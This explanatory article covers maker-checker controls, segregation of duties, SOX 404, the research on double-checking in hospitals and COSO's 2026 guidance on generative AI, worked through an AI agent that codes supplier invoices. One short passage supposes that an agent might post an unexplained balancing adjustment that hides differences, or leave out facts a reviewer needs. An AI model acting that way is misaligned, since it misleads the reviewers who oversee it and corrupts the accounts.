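# Maker-checker controls and segregation of duties when AI prepares the work

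## How maker-checker controls and segregation of duties work

A maker-checker control requires one person to prepare a transaction and another to approve it before it takes effect. The preparer (the maker) enters a payment, a journal entry, a reconciliation or a change to a supplier's details. The reviewer (the checker) compares the item with the evidence and approves it or sends it back. A four-eyes control is any rule that at least two people must see an item before it takes effect. Banks use such rules for payments, and companies, charities and government agencies use them for many other purposes. The reviewer may notice an honest mistake, and a dishonest preparer has to deceive or recruit the reviewer.

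Maker-checker is one form of segregation of duties, the wider principle of dividing a process so that no one person can both commit and conceal an error or fraud. Adding people does not achieve this by itself. If two employees can each pay suppliers and alter the books alone, either one could steal and hide the theft.

### The four duties

Accountants usually try to keep four duties apart. Authorising is deciding that a transaction may go ahead. Holding assets covers physical control of cash or stock and the power to release money from a bank account. Recording is entering transactions in the books. Reconciling is comparing the books with an independent record, such as a bank statement, and explaining any differences.

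Four duties make six pairs, and each pair leaves a different gap when one person holds both.

| Duties joined in one person | A fraud this allows | An error this lets through |
|---|---|---|
| Authorising and holding assets | Approving a payment to a sham supplier and releasing the money | A payment goes out on one person's mistaken belief that it is due |
| Authorising and recording | Writing off a friend's debt and booking it as an ordinary bad debt | One misreading of a contract shapes both the approval and the entry |
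| Authorising and reconciling | Approving private expenses, then ticking them off the bank statement as expected | A duplicate payment looks right at month-end to the person who approved it twice |
| Holding assets and recording | Pocketing a customer's payment and entering a credit note so that nobody chases the customer | A miscounted delivery enters the stock records as counted |
| Holding assets and reconciling | Taking cash and explaining the gap as a deposit still on its way to the bank | The person who miscounted the cash repeats the mistake when checking the count |
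| Recording and reconciling | Covering an accomplice's theft with a false entry and clearing the difference | A wrong entry passes because its author tests it against the same wrong assumption |

Everything in the last column could happen without any employee being dishonest, though textbooks tend to present segregation of duties as a defence against theft.

A company with three people in its accounts department does not have enough staff to separate duties everywhere. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which sets the standards for auditors of US public companies, allows for this in *AS 2201*, its standard for audits of internal control. Under that standard, a smaller company may rely on alternative controls, and the auditor should evaluate whether they are effective. One example would be an owner who reads every line of the bank statement.

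### A bank payment, step by step

Suppose a company owes a supplier $48,200. A clerk logs in to the payment system with her own credentials and enters the supplier's account number, the amount, the date and the invoice number. The system saves the payment as pending, and no money moves. Her login lets her create payments but not approve them. A well-configured system also stops people from approving items they created, even if they are allowed to do both.

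The system next compares the amount with a table of limits. A payment of this size might need one manager's approval, and a payment above $250,000 might need two. The manager logs in separately, often with a one-time code as well as a password, and opens the pending item. The screen shows only what the clerk typed, so the manager must check it against the invoice, the purchase order, a record that the goods arrived, and the supplier's bank details from a source the clerk does not control. If the invoice is for $42,800, the clerk has swapped two digits, and the manager rejects the payment with a reason. If everything matches, the manager approves the payment and the bank releases the money.

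Any change to the payment after approval should cancel the approval. Otherwise the clerk could get approval for a small sum and then increase it. The system also logs who created the payment, who approved it and when. Later, a third employee reconciles the bank statement with the books, which can reveal a payment that bypassed the approval screen.

A common weak point is the supplier's stored bank details. If the clerk alone can change them, a payment with the right name and amount can still reach the wrong account. Companies therefore often put changes to supplier details under maker-checker too.

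Software can require a second person to approve an invoice, but it can't ensure that they looked at it first.

### An AI agent as the preparer

An AI agent could take the clerk's place at a company that receives 12,000 supplier invoices a month, or roughly 570 each working day. An AI agent is an AI system that carries out several steps and acts in other software, rather than only answering questions. The agent would read each invoice, code it, and propose both the accounting entry and the payment, which a person would then approve.

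Most of the accounting judgment is in coding, which means choosing an account, a department and a period for each invoice. For example, an agent might process an $18,000 invoice for a twelve-month software licence that starts on 1 October, at a company whose financial year ends in December. The agent extracts the supplier, date and amount, matches them to a purchase order, and codes the invoice. The correct entry charges three months, or $4,500, to this year and carries the other $13,500 forward as a prepaid asset. If the agent charges the full $18,000 to this year, the accounts are wrong, but the supplier still receives the right amount on the right day. A reviewer who sees the job as stopping bad payments will miss the error.

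The four duties remain separate on an organisation chart: the agent prepares the record, a person authorises it, treasury staff control the bank account, and someone else reconciles. But the approval may no longer be an independent check, because the approver relies on a summary, matched documents and an explanation that the agent may also have supplied.

Reporting from late 2026 suggests that arrangements broadly of this kind are no longer unusual, though it is better evidence of the direction of change than of how many finance departments are involved. O'Bannon (2026), in *AI Moves Into High-Stakes Financial Judgments, Raising the Bar for Governance*, reported that AI has moved beyond operational and analytical tasks into the estimates and judgments that external auditors review. Invoice coding is at the routine end of that range. Klokner (2026), in *AI in the Audit Room*, found that most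 organisations now use AI and have a policy for it, but far fewer test whether the policy works. Internal auditors often find errors in AI output only after it has reached the board, a regulator or the public. A working approval step would have stopped at least some of those errors earlier.

### Internal control over financial reporting and the COSO framework

At a public company, the invoice approval is part of internal control over financial reporting (ICFR), the processes that give reasonable assurance that the company's financial statements are reliable. Under the PCAOB definition, ICFR includes keeping accurate and reasonably detailed records, making payments only with proper authorisation, and preventing or promptly detecting unauthorised use of assets that could materially affect the statements. Approving supplier invoices contributes to all three. Reasonable assurance is less than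 certainty because, according to the standard, people can misjudge, colleagues can collude and managers can override controls.

A company needs some yardstick for deciding whether its ICFR is effective. Most US public companies use the 2013 framework of the Committee of Sponsoring Organizations of the Treadway Commission (COSO), a group of five accounting and finance associations. COSO added guidance on AI in 2026, but the 2013 framework remains the yardstick. It has five components, which contain 17 principles between them:

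- The control environment (five principles) covers integrity, oversight by the board, competence and accountability. In the invoice example, it includes whether a reviewer who rejects many items gets support or gets pressure to speed up.
- Risk assessment (four principles) is where the company works out what could go wrong, such as duplicate invoices, invented suppliers, or a change of technology that brings new kinds of error.
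- Control activities (three principles) are the actions that address those risks. The approval belongs here, along with payment limits and restrictions on access.
- Information and communication (three principles) concerns whether people receive the information they need. An approver who cannot see the original invoice has a problem of this kind.
- Monitoring (two principles) means checking over time that the other components still work.

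COSO treats internal control as effective only when all five components are present, functioning and operating together. So requiring approval in the system is not enough. A company also needs competent approvers with usable information, and someone has to check whether approvals have become a formality.

The US government uses much the same structure for its own agencies. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), the audit arm of Congress, sets out the five components and 17 principles in its *Standards for Internal Control in the Federal Government* (2025). It places segregation of duties under principle 10, which covers the design of control activities.

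### What the Sarbanes-Oxley Act requires

Two sections of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 matter most here. Section 302 requires the chief executive and chief financial officer to personally certify the company's periodic reports, including their responsibility for internal control. Section 404 divides the assessment of internal control over financial reporting (ICFR) between management and the auditor.

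Section 404(a) requires each annual report to state that management is responsible for establishing and maintaining ICFR, and to give management's assessment of whether ICFR was effective at the end of the financial year. Section 404(b) requires the accounting firm that audits the financial statements to attest to, and report on, management's assessment. The auditor must apply the same framework that management used, such as COSO.

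Only some public companies need the auditor's attestation. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator, sorts companies largely by public float, the market value of the shares that outside investors hold. Companies with a float of $75 million or more generally need the attestation. Smaller companies with annual revenues below $100 million are exempt, and so are "emerging growth companies". A company can keep that status for up to five years after its initial public offering if it stays below certain limits on size and borrowing.

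In May 2026, the SEC proposed to narrow this group sharply. Under the SEC's *Enhancement of Emerging Growth Company Accommodations and Simplification of Filer Status* (2026), only "large accelerated filers" would need the attestation. Ho's *SEC Proposes Expanding Sarbanes-Oxley Auditor Attestation Exemptions, Other Reforms to Boost IPOs* reports that the float threshold for that tier would rise from $700 million to $2 billion. A newly public company would also have at least five years before it could enter the tier. The Center for Audit Quality's *ICFR's Role in the Public Company Accountability Framework* cites the SEC's estimate that about 60% of the companies that now need an attestation would no longer need one. The companies left in the top tier would make up 19.2% of roughly 6,000 domestic filers but 93.5% of total public float, according to SEC figures in Hunton's *SEC Proposes Changes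 to Public Company Filer Status Framework*.

The measure's comment period closed on 20 July 2026, and it was still a proposal at the end of October. Even if it were adopted, management's duties would remain, because section 404(a) would still apply to every filer, as Frazier & Deeter's *SOX 404(b) Changes* points out.

The SEC argues that the change would lower costs, which it expects to encourage more companies to go public and stay public. It cites a 2025 GAO report which found that complying with section 404 burdens smaller companies more, relative to their size. It concedes that investors would probably lose something. A 2011 study by its own staff found strong evidence that the auditor's work on ICFR makes companies' disclosures about their controls more reliable. Georgiev (2026), a law professor at the University of Miami, supports simpler tiers but opposes the current proposal. In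 his letter to the SEC, he objects that the proposal would make non-attestation the default for about 81% of domestic filers, and he doubts that Congress gave the SEC authority for so large a change.

For AI-prepared work, this would mean less outside evidence that the controls work. Suppose the company with 12,000 invoices a month has a public float of $1 billion. Its management would still have to assess whether the approval step works, but no auditor would have to give an opinion on ICFR as a whole. However, the auditor of the financial statements must still understand the relevant controls, may test some of them, and must report in writing any significant deficiencies or material weaknesses it finds.

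### Kinds of control, and how badly one can fail

The PCAOB divides controls into preventive ones, which aim to stop an error or fraud from occurring, and detective ones, which aim to find one that has already occurred. Approving an invoice before the entry posts is preventive, while the monthly bank reconciliation is detective. The same task can be either, depending on when it happens. If the company lets the agent post small invoices immediately and a person reviews them on Friday, the review is detective, and some of the money may already have been paid out. Effective ICFR often combines both kinds. The GAO standards for federal agencies put preventive controls first, and the 2025 revision strengthened that emphasis.

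A control can be deficient in its design or operation. A test of design checks whether the control would prevent or detect material misstatements if people with the necessary authority and competence carried it out as prescribed. A test of operation checks whether the control runs as prescribed in practice and whether the person performing it has that authority and competence.

In the $18,000 licence example, the control's design is deficient if the approval screen shows the supplier, amount and account code but not the dates the licence covers, because even a diligent approver cannot tell that the entry is wrong. If the screen shows the dates and the approver clicks through without reading them, the design may be sound, but the operation is deficient. The operation is also deficient if the approver reads the dates but has never learned how prepaid costs work, since the test of operation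 includes the approver's competence.

Under AS 2201, an auditor who finds no misstatements in other audit tests cannot infer from this that a control works and must test the control itself. This matters when an AI preparer makes few mistakes, because the books will look good whether or not the approver is paying attention. However, a control does not have to operate without any deviations to count as effective.

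An auditor who finds a deficiency then grades its severity. The lowest grade is a plain deficiency, which means that the design or operation of a control does not allow people, in the normal course of their work, to prevent or detect misstatements on time. A significant deficiency is serious enough to deserve the attention of those who oversee the company's financial reporting, but less severe than a material weakness. In the PCAOB's terms, a deficiency is a material weakness when it leaves a "reasonable possibility" that the company's controls will not prevent a material misstatement or detect it on time. A misstatement is material, roughly, if a reasonable investor would consider it important.

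The grade depends on how likely the controls are to miss a misstatement and how large it could be, not on whether one has happened. Suppose the company treats $5 million as material and its approval screen leaves out the licence dates. If the company buys $400,000 of one-year licences and service contracts each year, with start dates spread evenly, about half of that cost belongs to the following year. The agent's error could understate prepaid assets by around $200,000, which on its own would probably remain a plain deficiency. With $40 million of such contracts, the possible understatement is about $20 million, and the same omission could be a material weakness.

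Another control may reduce the severity of the deficiency. If the finance director reviews all large annual contracts at year-end and recalculates the prepaid portion, that review could compensate for the gap, as long as it is precise enough to catch a misstatement that could be material. A quick comparison of total software spending with last year's would probably not be precise enough, especially if the agent made the same error last year. Several modest deficiencies that affect the same account may together amount to a material weakness.

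More severe deficiencies have more serious consequences. The auditor must report material weaknesses in writing to management and to the audit committee, the group of directors that oversees financial reporting. The auditor must also report significant deficiencies to the audit committee in writing, and lesser deficiencies to management in writing. A company with even one material weakness at year-end cannot call its ICFR effective. If the company needs an attestation, the auditor must then issue an adverse opinion on ICFR, even if every figure in the financial statements is right. The only exception is when limits on the scope of the audit prevent the auditor from giving an opinion at all.

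## What a second person adds, and when the second check fails

To grade a weak approval step, a company has to estimate what the reviewer would have caught. A second person can catch honest mistakes and deter theft. The reviewer has to examine the item with some care to catch mistakes, but deterring theft requires less, because a thief may hold back if the reviewer might look.

When an AI agent prepares the work, a reviewer can still catch its mistakes, at least in principle. But the need for an accomplice mostly no longer deters fraud, because the agent does not stand to gain money or lose a job. People around the agent may still want to steal, and the approval step protects against them less well than it did when the preparer was also a person.

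### How many errors survive a review

If the preparer's error rate is *e* and the reviewer's detection rate (the share of errors the reviewer catches) is *d*, the share of all items still wrong after review is *e*(1 − *d*). At the company with 12,000 invoices a month, an agent that gets 2% of them wrong makes 240 errors. A reviewer who catches 80% of those errors finds 192 and misses 48. Both rates are assumed for illustration.

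This calculation assumes the reviewer is equally likely to catch every error, which overstates how much the reviewer will catch. The Institute for Safe Medication Practices (ISMP), a US organisation that works to prevent medication errors, explains why in *Independent Double Checks* (2019). The paper distinguishes slips that arise within one person, such as a miscalculation, from errors that arise from the surroundings, such as a badly designed label. A second person will rarely repeat a random slip, but a confusing label can mislead both people, even if they work separately.

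Invoices offer plenty of confusing labels. A supplier may state the service period only in an attachment that neither the agent nor the reviewer opens. The company's coding guide may be out of date, so that both follow it to the same wrong account. If a share *c* of the errors is invisible to both parties, the share of items that stay wrong is:

*e*[*c* + (1 − *c*)(1 − *d*)]

If *c* is 25%, 60 of the 240 errors are invisible to the reviewer, who misses 36 of the other 180. That leaves 96 wrong invoices, twice as many as before, although the reviewer is just as diligent. The table shows the effect of changing one assumption at a time.

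| Assumed change | Invisible errors | Visible errors missed | Invoices still wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (*e* = 2%, *d* = 80%, *c* = 25%) | 60 | 36 | 96 |
| The reviewer catches 95% of visible errors | 60 | 9 | 69 |
| A second reviewer, just as good, also checks every invoice | 60 | 7 | 67 |
| Half as many errors are invisible (*c* = 12.5%) | 30 | 42 | 72 |
| The agent makes half as many errors (*e* = 1%) | 30 | 18 | 48 |

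Better or additional reviewers cannot bring the total below 60, because some errors are not visible to any reviewer. Halving the share of errors that reviewers cannot see helps almost as much as hiring a second reviewer, and might only require showing the reviewer a document that the screen now leaves out. If the company adds another AI model as the second reviewer, the two models may also miss the same errors.

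These averages don't show that people and software tend to distribute their errors differently. A tired clerk's typing errors scatter across many invoices, while an agent that misreads one supplier's invoice layout may make the same mistake on all 50 invoices from that supplier. If a reviewer recognises the mistake once, they can have someone search for the other 49, but a reviewer who finds the treatment plausible will probably approve all 50. Two months with the same error rate can therefore leave very different numbers of errors uncorrected.

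The detection rate also varies greatly with the type of error and the way people check, so a single assumed figure such as 80% is a simplification. ISMP lists studies in which a second check caught 95% of dispensing errors in a pharmacy but 58% of drug errors during anaesthesia. In one simulation, nurses caught 15% of wrong-patient errors with a checklist that did not prompt them to verify the patient's identity, and 80% with one that did. In another, pairs of nurses caught every wrong vial but only 33% of the dosing errors, which they could not find without calculating the dose from the patient's weight. An accounts department might likewise catch nearly every wrong supplier name but miss most costs booked to the wrong year.

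### Independent and informed checks

In an independent check, the reviewer works out the answer from the source documents without knowing the preparer's answer. In an informed check, which researchers who study hospitals call "primed", the reviewer sees or hears the preparer's answer first. Much of the best evidence on the difference comes from hospitals, because many of them require two nurses to check a dose before a patient receives it.

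In *Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors*, Westbrook and colleagues (2021) studied 298 nurses giving 5,140 doses to 1,523 patients on nine wards of a children's hospital in Sydney. Trained observers followed the nurses and recorded each dose and how the nurses had checked it. A reviewer who did not know which doses had been double-checked then compared these records with the patients' charts. An error was any departure from the prescription, the manufacturer's instructions or hospital policy, apart from errors of timing. This broad definition helps to explain the high error rates.

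The hospital's policy required independent checks for 3,563 of the doses and told nurses not to give each other details beforehand, but nurses checked only 36 of those doses (1%) independently. They made an informed check for 92.5% and an incomplete check or none for 6.5%. The doses that two nurses had checked had 72 errors per 100, compared with 71 per 100 for the rest. After adjusting for differences between nurses, patients and ward conditions, Westbrook and colleagues estimated that the odds of an error with a double-check were 0.89 times the odds without one (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.21). The data are therefore consistent with a moderate benefit, no benefit or a slight harm.

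The study is evidence that informed checks add little, but it included only 36 independent checks, too few to assess whether those work better. It was also observational, and its comparison group of 231 doses was small. For another 1,577 doses, the policy let nurses decide whether to get a second check, and they asked for one on 416. Those 416 doses had 29 errors per 100, compared with 37 per 100 for the rest. A check may help more when someone asks for it because of a doubt, although nurses may also have chosen to check different kinds of doses.

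*Understanding the informal aspects of medication processes to maintain patient safety*, an ethnographic study of children's units, helps explain why nearly everyone ignored the instruction to check independently. It found that nurses had settled on informed checks as a practical way to supply the two signatures the rules required. The result was "performative at best". One nurse saw no reason to repeat the whole process for a dose that had been right on Wednesday and hadn't changed since. Someone approving the same supplier's invoice for the ninth month in a row could easily reason the same way.

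A later randomised trial did make nurses check independently. Westbrook (2026), in *Outdated, overused and ineffective*, describes it as the first test of whether independence improves error detection. In simulated sessions, 82 nurses gave medicines with errors the researchers had planted. Nurses checking alone caught 66.3% of the errors, and pairs checking independently caught 77.7%. Only nurses with at least five years' experience did better in pairs, with their detection rate rising from 63.2% to 82.5%. Many participants also said they could not check this way on a busy ward.

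Independence therefore helped, but by less than multiplying the two nurses' miss rates would predict. If each nurse misses 33.7% of errors and the two misses are unrelated, both should miss only about 11%, and the pair should catch 89%. They actually caught about 78%, possibly because some errors were invisible to both nurses. If that were the whole explanation, about 20% of the errors would have been invisible, and each nurse would have caught about 83% of the rest. These figures are close to the values assumed for the invoices, but they come from a rough calculation about nurses and are weak evidence about accountants.

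Another part of the shortfall is probably due to social loafing, the tendency to try less hard on a shared task. In the trial, less experienced nurses caught noticeably more errors when checking alone than when they were the first of two checkers. Cymek (2018), in *Redundant Automation Monitoring*, found the same tendency among people watching an automated system for failures. Participants who shared the job and expected only the team's performance to be assessed made fewer cross-checks and found 25% fewer failures than people working alone. Together, the two partners did no better than one person. When participants expected feedback on their individual performance, they worked about as hard as people on their own, and the pairs did better than individuals.

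Westbrook concludes that hospitals should stop requiring double-checks and let nurses decide when a second look is worthwhile. ISMP still recommends double-checks, but only if they are independent, and only for a few high-risk tasks. The two disagree about how much independent checking can achieve in practice, but neither defends requiring a second person to check everything after seeing the first person's result, which is roughly the way many companies approve invoices.

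### Why an approval screen produces an informed check

ISMP gives the example of a nurse who holds up a syringe and a vial, says that this is five units of insulin, and asks a colleague to check it. The colleague now knows what to expect and is likely to see it. A typical approval screen also tells the reviewer what to expect. For the $18,000 software licence, it might show the supplier's name, the amount, "software expense", the current year and an Approve button, perhaps with a sentence from the agent explaining the choice. The entry looks reasonable, and the reviewer is likely to check only that. Someone starting from the contract would have to ask which months it covers.

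Companies have long had this problem with human preparers, because the manager who approves a clerk's payment also sees a finished answer. An agent may make it worse in two ways. A clerk's mistakes, such as swapped digits or a missing invoice number, are often recognizable, while an agent can produce a wrong entry that is tidy, complete and well explained. The agent may also choose which facts appear on the screen, and *c* rises if it leaves out one the reviewer needs.

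*What are we doing when we double check?* (Pfeiffer, Zimmermann and Schwappach, 2020) defines a check as a comparison of information from two or more different sources. By that definition, a reviewer who compares the agent's entry with the agent's own summary of the invoice has not made a check, because both come from the agent. Comparing the entry with the original invoice would count, even if the reviewer saw the entry first.

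The comparison with nurses is limited because invoices differ from medicines and the hospital studies did not involve AI. But an experiment with clerical work points the same way. *Comparing the Accuracy and Speed of Four Data-Checking Methods* (2019) reports how 412 students checked 20 data sheets that had been entered with deliberate errors. Students who retyped the data to compare the two versions corrected more errors than students who read through the finished entries, but they took much longer.

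*Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking*, a systematic review, recommends that the second nurse compare the prepared medicine with the original order before looking at the first nurse's check. An invoice reviewer could similarly decide on the account and period before opening the agent's proposal. But doing this for every invoice would take nearly as long as preparing the entries by hand.

### Two payments that nobody meant to make

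In August 2020, Citibank, which handled payments to the lenders on a loan to the cosmetics company Revlon, set out to pay them the interest due. Three people approved the transfer. None of them intended to repay the principal, but the bank sent about $900 million, which included the interest and the full principal.

Recovering the money was slow. According to the law firm Choate (2022), lenders who had received about $385 million agreed to return it. A group of hedge funds that managed money for other lenders refused to return more than $500 million. Judge Park (2022) explains in *In re: Citibank August 11, 2020* that people who receive money by mistake usually have to give it back, but a narrow exception can protect someone to whom the payer owed the money. In February 2021, a federal district court in New York applied this exception and let the funds keep the payments. An appeals court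 vacated that judgment in September 2022, more than two years after the transfer.

Under the assumptions used for the invoices, two reviewers who each independently catch 80% of visible errors would both miss one only 4% of the time. But at Citibank, all three people approved a payment that differed from the one they intended. Approvers who compare a payment with what they intended can't detect such a difference unless a screen or another record shows what the system is about to do. Without that record, the error is invisible to them, and a fourth approver would probably have missed it too.

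Citigroup, the bank's parent company, had a different kind of failure in April 2024. The Irish Times' *Citigroup erroneously credited client account with $81 trillion instead of $280* (2025) reports that a payments employee made the error in an internal transfer, and a second official assigned to check the transaction before processing missed it. A third employee noticed a problem with the bank's account balances 90 minutes after the payment posted, and the bank reversed the payment several hours later.

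The checker must have been able to see an error as large as $81 trillion, so this looks like a failure of detection. Requiring the checker to retype the amount might have been enough to prevent it. The third employee caught the error after seeing its effect on the balances, whereas the first two had dealt with the transaction itself. Fortune (2025) presented the catch as a sign that banks still need skilled accountants. That may be right, but it also shows the advantage of keeping reconciliation separate from approval, which would work the same way if an agent had prepared the transfer.

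### What requiring an accomplice achieves

The argument that a second person helps prevent fraud also rests on multiplying probabilities. If each employee has a 10% chance of going along with a particular fraud, and two employees decide independently, both would go along with it only 1% of the time. *Bringing the Four-Eyes-Principle to the Lab* (Schikora, 2011) tested this reasoning at the University of Munich and found the opposite.

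In Schikora's game, a participant playing a client could offer an official a bribe of up to 12 units, which the experimenter tripled. The official could reject it and keep only the untripled sum, or accept it and keep the tripled amount. An official who accepted then chose whether to deliver a favour, which gave the client 16 units, cost the official 4 and cost the public 24. Other participants or a medical charity bore the public's loss. In some groups one official decided alone, and in others two decided together. If the two still disagreed after a second vote and a minute of online chat, the honest choice prevailed, so either official could block a corrupt deal.

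Pairs of officials completed more corrupt deals than single officials did, although the veto should have made corruption rarer. Each group played ten rounds, so a client and officials who kept returning each other's favours could all profit. Schikora concluded from the votes and chat messages that pairs were better at working this out, and that talk of profit crowded out concern for the public.

Other experiments have produced conflicting results. Horten, in *The Effect of Communication on the Usefulness of the Four Eyes Principle*, counts two in which the four-eyes principle increased corruption and one, by Bodenschatz and Irlenbusch, in which it reduced it. Bodenschatz and Irlenbusch added the second person on the briber's side. Their game also included a 0.3% chance of detection, punished by exclusion from the experiment. Adding the second person made no difference when participants played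 once, but it reduced bribes when they played repeatedly.

None of these games closely resembles an accounts department. Schikora's officials could veto a deal but could not report each other, whereas a clerk who suggests a fraud to a manager risks dismissal and prosecution. In many maker-checker systems, the preparer and the reviewer also act one after the other and do not need to discuss each item. The experiments still cast doubt on multiplying the two probabilities, because two people who talk and share the proceeds do not decide independently. A company gets more protection from a reviewer who has little contact with the preparer and nothing to gain from the payment.

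When an agent prepares the work, there may be no second person to recruit. Suppose a manager wants to pay a sham supplier. When a clerk prepared the payments, the manager had to persuade the clerk to enter a false invoice, or hope that the clerk would not ask questions. Now the manager only has to get the invoice into the agent's inbox. The agent codes it like any other, and the manager approves it. The software detects no breach of the rule against approving one's own entries, because the manager did not create the entry. On the earlier assumption, the chance that everyone needed for the fraud will agree to it is back to 10%.

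Someone who can change the agent's instructions or a supplier's bank details has a similar advantage, since only the reviewer could stop them. The agent might also produce an entry that looks like a cover-up. For example, an agent asked to clear unexplained differences might post an adjustment that makes the accounts balance without explaining the differences. The threat of exposure would not have deterred the agent, so the reviewer has to catch the entry as an error.

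A company could set up the agent to flag suspicious invoices, replacing some of what an alert clerk used to do. But if the flags go only to the manager who approves the payments, they will not stop that manager from stealing. Someone else needs to see them, and the company still needs different people to control supplier details and reconcile the bank account.

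## How COSO's guidance classifies work that an AI prepares

A company that replaces a clerk with an AI agent has to decide how much assurance its approval step still provides. *Achieving Effective Internal Control Over Generative AI (GenAI)* (Emett, Eulerich et al., 2026) offers a way to decide this. COSO commissioned the guidance from three academics, an auditor at EY and a finance director at Meta, and released it on 23 February 2026. It applies COSO's 2013 framework to generative AI, meaning AI that produces new content such as text or accounting entries, and to agents built on it.

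The guidance is not binding. KPMG's *COSO releases GenAI roadmap* (2026) notes that the guidance neither updates the 2013 framework nor sets required controls. A company that departs from it does not automatically have a control deficiency, though its auditor may ask why.

### Outputs as claims

Generative AI works with probabilities and can be confidently wrong, so Emett and colleagues conclude that controls should treat its outputs as "claims requiring validation". The agent's entry charging the whole $18,000 software licence to this year is in effect a claim that the full cost belongs there. That claim must be checked against a separate source, such as the contract.

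COSO's earlier guidance, *Achieving Effective Internal Control Over Robotic Process Automation* (Eulerich, Gruene and Wood, 2024), covered more predictable software, namely "bots" that carry out repetitive tasks by following fixed rules. Most of its controls protect the bot and its code. A company should keep a list of its bots, restrict who can change them, test each change, and have someone other than the developer put it into live use. Auditors should also be able to retrace and reproduce whatever a bot did unattended.

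Those controls suit a bot because its mistakes repeat. If a rule charges every software invoice to the current year, the bot will get the licence wrong every time, and anyone who reruns it can find the faulty rule. A corrected rule stays correct until someone changes it. An agent might handle one licence properly in October and a similar one wrongly in November because the second supplier worded its invoice differently or the AI vendor updated the model in between. *Considering Recent COSO Guidance*, an article from the Tennessee Society of Certified Public Accountants, notes that companies have usually applied the COSO framework to systems with repeatable, traceable logic, which generative AI often lacks.

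Emett and colleagues keep the older controls and extend them to the parts of an AI system that shape its output, including prompts (the written instructions the model receives), confidence thresholds and the documents the system may consult. Each needs a version history, an approval process and a way to restore the previous version. But an agent can produce a wrong entry even when nobody has changed anything, so the company also has to validate its output.

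COSO's guidance also advises companies to ask first whether a task needs generative AI. Spreading $18,000 over twelve months is simple arithmetic once the dates are known, so the company could have the agent find the dates and ordinary software do the calculation. That would leave one fewer claim to check.

### The eight capability types

Emett and colleagues classify AI by what it does rather than by product name, because product names change too quickly to be useful. They list eight capability types, each with its own risks, suggested controls and measurements. The table applies these types to supplier invoices, with example tasks and mistakes.

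| Capability type | Possible task in the invoice process | Possible mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Data extraction and ingestion | Reading the supplier, amount and dates | Misreading a date on a poor scan |
| Data transformation and integration | Translating suppliers' descriptions into the company's categories | Putting a whole class of purchases in the wrong category |
| Automated transaction processing and reconciliation | Matching invoices to purchase orders and posting entries | Charging a full year's licence to three months |
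| Workflow orchestration and autonomous task execution | Choosing who approves each invoice | Sending an invoice to the person who placed the order |
| Judgment, forecasting and insight generation | Estimating the cost of services not yet billed | Using last year's prices |
| AI-powered monitoring and continuous review | Looking for duplicate invoices | Missing a duplicate in another currency |
| Knowledge retrieval and summarization | Summarising a contract for the approver | Leaving out the licence dates |
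| Human–AI collaboration | Answering the approver's questions | Giving a plausible but wrong reason for an entry |

COSO's guidance suggests different amounts of human involvement for different types of work. For extraction, low-confidence readings would go to a person, and two people would review each new document template. For posting and reconciliation, people would periodically redo reconciliations by hand. For forecasts and judgments, a qualified reviewer would check every material output.

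A single invoice agent could cover six or seven of these types, so the classification is harder to use than it looks in the table. KPMG warns that a company that assesses each capability separately can miss problems that arise when one passes information to the next. For example, the extraction step might read the licence dates correctly and the summary step might then omit them, even though each had passed its own accuracy test.

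### When management relies on the AI

Under the working definition in COSO's guidance, AI reliance occurs when management depends on an AI system's output as part of its evidence that an ICFR control is well designed or works in practice. Emett and colleagues give one example of reliance and one of non-reliance. Management relies on the AI if the software matches journal entries to supporting documents and management approves the posting using only the AI's output. It does not rely on the AI if the software suggests matches and a control owner (the person responsible for the control) redoes the matching for all or a sample of the items and documents the review.

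Suppose the agent has charged the $18,000 licence to this year, and the entry is waiting for approval. One approver relies on the AI: she reads the agent's summary, sees that the invoice matches a purchase order, and clicks Approve. Instead of relying on the AI, another approver opens the contract, finds the start date and works out the correct charge of $4,500. He rejects the entry, and after the agent corrects it, he records his calculation and approves the new version.

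The next invoice is for office chairs, and the agent has coded it correctly. The first approver again reads only the summary, while the second compares the entry with the order, the delivery record and the invoice. Both click Approve, and the system logs only a name, a time and an approval for each. Nobody could tell from that log whether management had relied on the AI, because that depends on what the approver did before clicking.

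Many reviews will fall in between. An approver might check the supplier and the amount against the original invoice but accept the agent's choice of accounting period. On a natural reading of the definition, management relies on the AI for the period but not for the amount. If the approver asks a second AI model to check the entry, management has probably shifted its reliance to that model. A company that labels the whole approval step "non-reliance" could therefore be right about some details of the entry and wrong about others.

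The guidance is also imprecise about samples, since redoing all 12,000 invoices and redoing 60 of them both seem to count as non-reliance. At the error rate assumed earlier, 240 of the month's invoices are wrong. A random sample of 60 would contain one or two of them on average, and about 30% of the time it would contain none. If the agent has misread all 50 invoices from one supplier, the sample has about a 22% chance of including any of them. So a sample can give a rough idea of how accurate the agent is, but redoing it corrects very few errors unless each error found prompts a wider search.

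BDO's *Artificial Intelligence*, from another large accounting firm, describes COSO's test as dependence on AI output "without sufficiently re-performing or independently validating" the work. COSO's own definition does not contain that condition, but it seems a sensible addition, because checking a token sample would no longer be enough to avoid reliance. However, BDO does not explain how much re-performance is sufficient either.

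### The evidence that reliance requires

Reliance is allowed, but it brings a heavier burden of proof. Emett and colleagues say that the company should then meet the usual evidence standards for ICFR, and they list three requirements:

- a record of the prompt, the configuration and the model version
- a clear reason for the choice of sample, and a record of how the company resolved exceptions
- enough retained evidence to support both the design and the operation of the control

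For the licence, this would mean keeping the agent's instructions and model version from the day it coded the invoice, the documents it used, the entry it proposed and the approver's decision. If the company tests a sample of the agent's entries, it should be able to explain why it tested 60 entries rather than 600, and what it did about the errors it found. BDO adds that general IT controls, such as those over access and software changes, matter much more when management relies on the AI.

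These records can show which model and which instructions produced an entry, but not whether the entry is right. A company might document every version of its agent and still charge the licence to the wrong year.

The guidance also gives companies an incentive to describe their approvers as redoing the AI's work, even if most of them just read the summary. When management does not rely on the AI, the evidence "may be proportionately lower", so the company may have fewer records to keep. Whether auditors accept that description depends on how they test the review. Elggren, Qiu and Norton (2026), in *AI for ICFR*, an article from the consulting firm Crowe, expect the evidence to include a sign-off, re-performance or documented corroboration for each item reviewed. A sign-off alone would not help much to show who redid the work, since both approvers of the office chairs would have one.

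### The auto-posting example

In one of the guidance's examples, a reconciliation agent posts most items without human review. It gives each proposed match a confidence score and posts the item automatically only if the score is above a validated threshold and the item breaks no policy rule. Everything else goes to a queue, with enough context for a person to review it. Changing the threshold requires approval from more than one party and a record of the evidence. After a change, the company samples the results for accuracy. It also continuously monitors the model's behaviour for shifts.

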